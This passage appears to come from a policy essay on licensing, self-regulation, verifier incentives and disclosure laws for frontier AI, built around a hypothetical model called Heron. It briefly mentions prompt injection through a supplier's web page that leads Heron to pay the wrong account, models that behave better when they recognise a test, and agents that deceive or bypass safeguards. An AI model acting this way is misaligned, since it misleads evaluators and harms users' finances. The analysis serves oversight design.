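Northgate then submits a safety case. Its main claim is that Heron is acceptably safe for business customers who reach it through Northgate's own servers. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, support the main one. One is that an amateur with Heron is no closer to making a pathogen than an amateur with a search engine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology. With a safety case, the agency can at least see which claim fails when a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

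An outside evaluator attacks Heron with and without its safeguards. In 3 of 100 trials, instructions hidden on a supplier's web page cause Heron to pay the wrong account. Northgate retrains the model, and it passes all 300 new trials. That result does not rule out a 1 per cent failure rate, because a model that failed that often would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 100,000 agents that each encountered one such page a day could make 1,000 wrong payments daily.

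The agency therefore approves Heron with conditions. The licence lasts 18 months, caps the size of payments, restricts the strongest cyber functions to vetted customers and forbids Northgate from publishing the parameters. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats training, release of parameters and access through the developer's servers as separate points for approval, so an agency can approve one and refuse another.

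After release, Northgate reports incidents and carries out the further studies its licence requires. Drug regulators have had trouble with this stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research. A licence condition may achieve little without a deadline and an automatic penalty. At renewal, Northgate has to make its case again using Heron's actual record.

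Suppose researchers find a reliable way around Heron's safeguards in the fourteenth month. The agency suspends the cyber functions, and when Northgate fails to fix the problem, it revokes the licence. By now hospitals use Heron to order supplies, and switching it off everywhere at once would itself be a common-cause failure. The original licence should therefore have required a withdrawal plan, with replacement systems and a short period of restricted service.

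### Two kinds of error

A regulator can wrongly approve a product or wrongly refuse one, and delay is a temporary form of wrongful refusal. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, illustrate wrongful approval with Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004. A controversial memorandum by an FDA scientist linked the drug to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Their example of wrongful delay is beta blockers, which defenders of self-regulation also cite. One researcher estimated that late approval in the United States caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting caution that the estimate lacked rigorous statistics and that they knew of no attempt to replicate it.

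Critics think officials worry too much about wrongful approval because it is so visible. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* gives the example of the swine flu vaccine approved in 1976, after which 532 people suffered paralysis and 32 of them died.

A regulator should be more cautious when the possible harm is larger. Let p be the chance that a model causes a disaster costing L, and let B be its benefit if it causes none. Approval has a higher expected value than refusal when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, or when p is less than B / (B + L). If B is $100 billion and L is $5 trillion, the regulator should refuse at any risk above about 2 per cent. If L is only $1 billion, it should approve unless the risk is above about 99 per cent.

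The regulator can also wait and learn more. If the risk is 1 per cent, with the same $100 billion benefit and $5 trillion loss, immediate approval has an expected value of $49 billion. Testing first raises that to $79 billion if the test costs $10 billion, including the delay, and catches four in five dangerous models without rejecting safe ones. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, derives the general result that when approval is hard to reverse, a rational regulator keeps waiting even after a product's expected benefits exceed its expected harm. The value of waiting shrinks as the regulator learns, so this does not justify indefinite delay.

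A veto also changes what companies do before they apply. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator has a higher standard than the firm. Suppose a promising product has succeeded in 4 of 10 early trials and a weaker one in 3 of 10, and the regulator requires an estimated success rate of at least 0.41. One more success brings the promising product to 5 out of 11, or 0.45, which meets the standard. The weaker product reaches only 4 out of 11, or 0.36, and needs a second success to get to 5 out of 12, or 0.42. The veto makes the firm run experiments that the regulator can see, when it might otherwise have launched either product at once, and the firm may drop a poor product without applying. The veto works less well on products just below the standard, which the regulator cannot reliably screen out.

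Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company depends on approval for its future products, so it has reason to be candid about the current one. This incentive should be strong for frontier developers, who release new models every few months. Approval may also help sellers. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examines how a regulator's review affects consumers' initial confidence in a product. A hospital that cannot test an AI agent itself might buy a licensed one sooner.

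### What regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors can measure

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use after laboratory work and several phases of human trials. It usually knows which harms to look for. For example, doctors have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, and can define it, count it and estimate its consequences. Patients in a trial also resemble later patients, so a harm that is rare in the trial will usually be rare in practice. An AI regulator can count failures too, but attackers choose their inputs after studying a model's defences, and nobody has a complete list of the harms to test for.

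The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft and, separately, the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it. Engineers load the structure on the ground and fly prototypes in a wide range of conditions, using well-established physics to choose the tests. *Certified Safe* calls the process remarkably successful, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 aboard Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which the FAA had certified. The record is still very good, but an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Copying also raises a different problem, because every copy of Heron is exact but a customer can change what it does by giving it new tools or further training.

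The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both the construction and the operation of reactors. Applicants estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then calculate the chance that enough of them fail together to damage the core. If two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, both fail once in a million, provided that the failures are independent. The failures at Fukushima in 2011 were not independent, because one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model, and independence is doubtful when one copy of a model monitors another. Reactors are also hard to build in secret. Carpenter and Ezell think that the owners of large data centres might notice a big training run, but cheaper training would be easier to hide.

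Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for drug-style approval of AI might not exist yet. They saw enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles. An agency that demanded proof as good as a drug trial would have to refuse every frontier model, so the agency needs a standard that the available evidence can sometimes meet. Drug approval developed over most of a century, often in response to disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from disasters is dangerous when the worst outcome may be hard to recover from.

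### China's filing regime

China has something close to licensing for public chatbots. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The law calls this a filing, but in practice providers wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept it before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A product that only calls a model the regulator has already accepted needs a lighter local registration.

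The assessment mainly screens what a model writes. The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks. The first group concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. Others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a forbidden list, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions on a list it should answer.

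This regime shows that a state can review hundreds of AI services before launch while its developers remain close to the frontier. It is much weaker evidence that a state can screen for catastrophic risks. A bank of questions will not reveal whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack over several days, and a 90 per cent pass rate would be far too low in tests for help with biological weapons. The Measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Comparisons between countries can hide such differences. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, combines approval, licensing and filing requirements in a single indicator.

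### Making a licence faster and less rigid

The FDA takes 6 to 10 months to decide on a drug after the company finishes its trials and applies. Critics of licensing estimate that many AI models last only 10 to 15 months, so a review as long as the FDA's would use up much of a model's commercial life. The Heron procedure saves time by settling the requirements during training. An agency can save more time by reserving full review for the models that need it.

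A law might have three tiers. Most models would need no approval. A new version of a licensed model would need only a short notice if it was no more dangerous than the original, and Northgate could release it after two weeks unless the agency objected. Full review would apply to a model that was materially more capable in a dangerous field or had materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic's framework already uses roughly this test to decide when a developer must publish a new system card. The agency should compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed, not its immediate predecessor, because ten updates that each improve a dangerous skill by 5 per cent improve it by 63 per cent in total.

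The thresholds between tiers will need frequent revision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any legal definition of frontier AI must be able to change over time, and Anthropic's framework would have an agency review its criteria at least once a year. A tiered system also depends on how well any threshold or test can sort models.

Legislators can also write the requirements as principles, such as a duty to protect a model's parameters from theft by a foreign intelligence service, instead of naming the encryption product that Northgate must use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that regulators begin with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as they learn what works. Under principles, however, Northgate cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy the agency, and officials have more discretion to favour or punish a company.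 The American government's informal control over releases in 2026 has made that worry more pressing.

Regulating by principles also requires more expert officials, because judging whether a company's security would defeat a foreign state takes far more skill than checking whether it has installed a product. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise would be open to capture. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year, and expects a shortage of specialists, whom AI companies can pay far more, to constrain it more than a shortage of computing power. Hiring people from those companies would help, but some of them will want to go back, so Khan recommends cooling-off periods and rules that keep officials away from cases involving their former employers.

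## Supervised self-regulation and licensed auditors

A licensing agency needs specialists, but AI companies can offer them higher pay. Several proposals therefore leave much of the technical work to private organisations, under government supervision. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces binding rules, and a public agency can change or overrule them. Other proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Under most of these designs, the companies pay the people who check them, an arrangement that has caused trouble in other industries.

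### How FINRA works

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the model for AI. FINRA is a private body that oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and on their own account. A firm must belong to FINRA to deal with the public. Fees from its more than 3,000 member firms give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as much as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

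FINRA's rules cover matters such as how firms supervise their staff, keep records and protect customers. To rewrite a rule, FINRA has to take public comments and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC also sets conditions for FINRA's board and currently requires most directors to be independent of the industry.

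If a broker persuades a client to trade excessively so that the broker can earn commissions, FINRA can examine the firm's records, order the broker to repay the client, and impose a fine, a suspension or a permanent ban. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much power a private body can exercise without government oversight. The same limit would apply to an AI regulator modeled on FINRA.

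### Hassabis and Thomas on compulsion

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. It would be an American standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. This avoids the weakness of compute thresholds, but nobody would know whether the rules apply to a model until someone had tested it.

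At first, developers would share frontier models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for agents that deceive people or try to bypass their safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which developers could not train their models to pass. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

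The compulsory stage would amount to licensing by an industry body. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough for the compulsory stage to begin, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. Meanwhile, a developer that set aside 30 days for testing might lose customers to one that did not. The plan also ties testing to release, so a developer would not have to submit a model that it used only internally.

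Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, would make membership compulsory from the start. Congress would require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join the Frontier Model Forum. It would also create an agency to supervise the Forum and recognise it as the industry's self-regulator. The Forum's rules would carry the force of federal law, and the agency would have the final say over them. When Thomas wrote, in April 2026, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI already belonged to the Forum.

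In Thomas's example, a model scores above a threshold on the Forum's test of biological risk. The developer must then run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If it releases the model without doing so, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum fails to act, the agency can sue.

Compulsory membership deals with the competitive problem, because a rival cannot gain by staying outside. A statute would also protect members from antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as a cartel. Hassabis's gradual approach, however, could begin without Congress, and no developer would have to pass a test before there was evidence that the test worked. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to submit models for testing immediately and letting the supervising agency decide when the models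 must also pass.

Either body would be much smaller than FINRA. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members and thinks that supervisors could watch them more closely because there would be so few. But each member would hold a seat on the board, so the independent directors would need at least 13 seats for a majority. Expulsion would also be a weaker threat, because developers would know that the regulator was reluctant to use it. When FINRA bans a small broker, the broker's customers move to another, whereas a ban on one of a dozen frontier developers could cut off thousands of businesses overnight.

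*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) recounts that three days after Hassabis published the essay, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-style body, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The September Accord instead relies on auditors and board committees.

### Private regulators in competition

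Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private regulators compete for AI companies' business. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private firms to achieve it. Every AI company must buy regulation from one of these firms but can choose which. Each regulator designs its own rules and tests and loses its licence if its clients miss the government's target.

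Competition among private regulators is attractive when nobody yet knows which tests are best, but measuring the outcome can be difficult. A government can count delivery robot accidents every month, but it cannot wait for engineered pandemics to happen before judging the regulators. For rare catastrophes, it would have to check their methods instead. Thomas objects that the government would then need to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the regulators' work.

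Dean Ball, who also helped write the proposal to regulate AI at the company level, would give developers an incentive to take part. Under his "private governance" plan, a developer can join a government-certified private body and receive a shield against liability in return. If the government decertifies the body for lax standards, every member loses the shield, so members have a reason to choose a strict body and watch one another. Thomas points out that this pressure is weaker in bodies with few members, which Ball's plan would allow for specialised uses. The shield may also leave victims unable to recover damages from a careless developer while its body remains certified.

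California's SB 813, still pending in April 2026, proposes a similar bargain. A state commission would license verification organisations, and developers that passed their checks would receive liability benefits. Developers would not have to take part.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026; H.R. 9925) would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The House referred it to two committees that day, and in early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action. On 19 November, Targeted News Service reported that Trahan had released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, so some of the July provisions may change.

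In the July text, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Falling share prices do not count as property damage, so a stock-market crash that trading agents set off would probably not qualify.

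The duties increase with a developer's size. To reach a higher tier, a developer and its affiliates must meet both the revenue test and the spending test.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outsider to audit compliance every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
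| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

The revenue test leaves a gap because a company that spent $20 billion on models for its own use and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even though the Act treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk. The compute threshold may leave a bigger gap, since it would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it, even as training becomes more efficient.

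#### What a verifier does

An ordinary compliance auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Using the earlier figures for a licensing decision, a model with $100 billion of benefits could meet that standard with nearly a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The verifier must therefore estimate both benefits and dangers, and much of the information about benefits will come from the developer.

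The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier has another 7 days to judge whether the response is adequate. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

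A verifier cannot itself stop a release. The July text sets fines for developers that withhold access or fail to respond, but no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation. This makes the scheme stronger than OpenAI's blueprint, in which nobody can block a release, but weaker than a licence.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Suppose a verifier reports that Heron, the imaginary model from the last section, could let attackers shut down hospitals' computers. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, but must first give Heron's developer, Northgate, notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

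Northgate has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. If Northgate asks on the last day and the Secretary takes the full 30, five days remain before the provisional order expires on day 45. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with a full written finding by then. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

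Northgate cannot challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order expires without being replaced, no court will review its merits. A federal court in Washington would hear a challenge to a final order, and could overturn that order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. These limits make sense when a few days' delay could be disastrous, but they also let a Secretary keep a harmless model off the market for weeks.

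In return, the government would give up some power. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration worried about such a risk could not use export controls instead, as the government did in June.

#### State laws and whistleblowers

States could no longer require AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits, as examples of such laws. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI and protect children. But the restriction on states covers developers of every size, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, so a state could not impose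 its own disclosure or audit rules on a smaller model it thought dangerous.

*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for displacing state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review. It also points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the Under Secretary. Nat Purser, policy director of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of frontier AI, was more enthusiastic. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", though with some improvements still to make.

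### Whether the fines would deter

The Act sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation of most of its main duties, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. If a large developer such as Northgate has annual revenue of $40 billion, Heron adds 10 per cent to it, and half of that addition is profit, then each day of Heron sales earns Northgate about $5.5 million in profit.

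Northgate releases Heron 30 days early by skipping tests that its safety framework requires. It gains about $164 million and owes at most $30 million for one continuing violation, so it comes out about $134 million ahead even if the government is certain to catch it. Defying an emergency order for the same 30 days could bring a $300 million fine, so defiance would be profitable only if the chance of receiving the full fine was below about 55 per cent.

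On the same assumptions, the $1 million fine equals the daily gain for a company with $7.3 billion in annual revenue. The top tier begins at $5 billion over three years, or less than $1.7 billion a year. The fine might therefore deter the smallest companies in that tier while barely affecting the largest.

The sanctions go beyond fines. The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, which might end Heron's early release within days, and anyone who wilfully defies an emergency order faces up to ten years in prison. Several violations at once would multiply the fine. Even so, Congress could easily make fines rise with the size of the company. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models, which would be $1.2 billion for Northgate.

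### When companies pay those who oversee them

The industry body that preceded FINRA failed to police its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. The SEC censured FINRA's predecessor in 1996 for inadequate enforcement, and the scandal led to more public representation on its board.

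Thomas also mentions Bernard Madoff, whose fraud went undetected inside a member firm until 2008. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite repeated complaints, so the case is weak evidence that an industry body does worse than an agency. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru later studied the disciplinary histories that FINRA publishes. They found that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Many of the offenders were still advising customers, even though their records were public.

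Credit rating agencies before 2008 are a closer parallel to licensed verifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues also make this comparison. The SEC officially recognised a small number of agencies, and the seller of a bond chose and paid the agency that rated it. An agency that refused to give a bank's mortgage securities the top rating, AAA, risked losing the bank's business to another agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's gave that rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them. The payments do not fully explain the failed ratings, because flawed models and falling house prices also contributed.

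In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the pressure on certifiers came through their employer. The FAA allows approved Boeing employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf because it has too few engineers to check everything. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA did not fully understand the change. MCAS played a central part in both fatal MAX crashes.

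A House committee's report on the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this certification work, in which 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020 but kept the practice. Flying had become much safer during decades of delegation, which suggests that delegation is dangerous when the agency hands over more than it can check.

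A verifier under the FRONTIER Act is better placed to report honestly than a Boeing employee or a rating agency. It works for a separate organisation, and its reports go straight to the government, so the developer cannot hide a bad one. But the developer still chooses the verifier and can replace it. If a verifier has two clients that each bring in $20 million of profit a year, it may lose one of them by writing an honest but damaging report. If it writes a lenient report instead, it loses both if the government discovers the leniency and revokes its licence. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent.

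With n equal clients, the break-even chance of discovery is 1/n, so a verifier with ten clients would have reason to be honest if the chance was above 10 per cent. The top tier will contain only a few developers, however. If one verifier checks them all, it can risk offending any one of them, but a danger it overlooks may go unnoticed throughout the industry, which would be a common-cause failure in oversight.

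The Act also gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few firms would accept the work if one claim could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes one of an auditor's main reasons to be careful, so the scheme relies heavily on the government being willing to revoke licences.

### Separating payment from choice

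Industry funding is less dangerous when the company paying cannot choose who receives the money. Brokers pay for FINRA, but they cannot take their fees to a more lenient regulator. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For one group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked through repeat measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

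Anthropic's framework would likewise allow an agency to assign evaluators at random, and Congress could add this power to the FRONTIER Act. Random assignment would probably work less well for frontier AI than it did in Gujarat. A second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the smoke from the same chimney, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Without an agreed measure, it is harder to tell a lenient evaluator from one who honestly disagrees.

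Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom work at the Council on Foreign Relations, would divide the work among separately funded organisations. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would receive no industry money. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that evaluators could compare their results. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. RAND, for example, could contribute its experience with classified work, alongside a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would commit money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

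This would remove a conflict of interest that remains in Thomas's design, where companies with seats on the board help write the rules they must follow. It would also lose some of the expertise Thomas wants to use, though developers could still explain their methods and lend engineers to build testing tools without voting on the standards. Funding is a harder problem. If Congress paid for standard-setting every year, it could cut the budget of a body whose findings it disliked. A compulsory levy on developers would be more stable, but Nguyen and colleagues' ban on industry money appears to rule it out.

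They also warn against relying on a certificate for one model at one moment, since models change so quickly, and would prefer to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. That requires good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A verifier who arrives in June will struggle to find out why a manager dismissed a safety warning in February unless somebody wrote down the reasons then.

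## Disclosure duties and liability without prior approval

Some lawmakers want to require developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and pay for the harm they cause, but to let them release models without anyone's permission.

The case for disclosure duties starts from how little anyone knows about the risks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that rules written too early may entrench ineffective methods, while waiting may leave society exposed. Disclosure produces evidence for later rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The same institute published Lyons's attack on vetting models before release, so disclosure can appeal to people who firmly oppose prior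 approval.

### Three state laws and the EU AI Act

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

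SB 53 lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum safety standard, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. If that declaration were true, the company would have met its duty to disclose.

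The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further, barring the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement in March 2026 that dropped this ban and moved the law closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights two remaining differences: a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

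From that date, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than licensing. According to PolicyRisk, a missing or false statement can cost $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

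Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids any payment that depends on the result. It also requires the auditor to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and to assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

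The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* predicts that these audits will be inconsistent and even meaningless without a trusted method of evaluation. That criticism has less force because the auditor checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe. However, a vague framework would leave the auditor little to check.

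Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report. But California's SB 53 already requires both. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models that it classifies as having "systemic risk". They must test the models (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, and must show that it complies in another way.

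Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. The EU requires no approval before release, but officials can intervene afterwards. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would delay many rules on high-risk uses of AI but not these duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
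|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations; others by designation |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any provider of a covered model |
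| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for compliance | None every year; the Code often calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
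| Latest change | Bill to strengthen it introduced on 7 December 2026 | Rewritten in March 2026 | Signed in July 2026 | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

The figures for Illinois fines come from Carahsoft, a technology supplier that summarised the signed law. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. California and New York impose them only on large developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without risking such a fine. The states' compute threshold also leaves a gap, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the company.

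### A federal version

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor of SB 315 in the Illinois House, would prefer Congress to set the standard, and told NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this."

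Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it replaces the state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. But replacing them with a weaker federal law would remove the only binding American disclosure duties. The earlier text of Illinois's SB 315 guards against part of this danger by letting a developer comply through federal rules only if they require audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's, though Congress could still override the state law outright.

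California is moving in the opposite direction. In *RTFB*, a commentary on two of the state's new bills, Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1 as a way to bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that some of the new proposals could conflict with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years.

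### What disclosure changes when nobody can block a release

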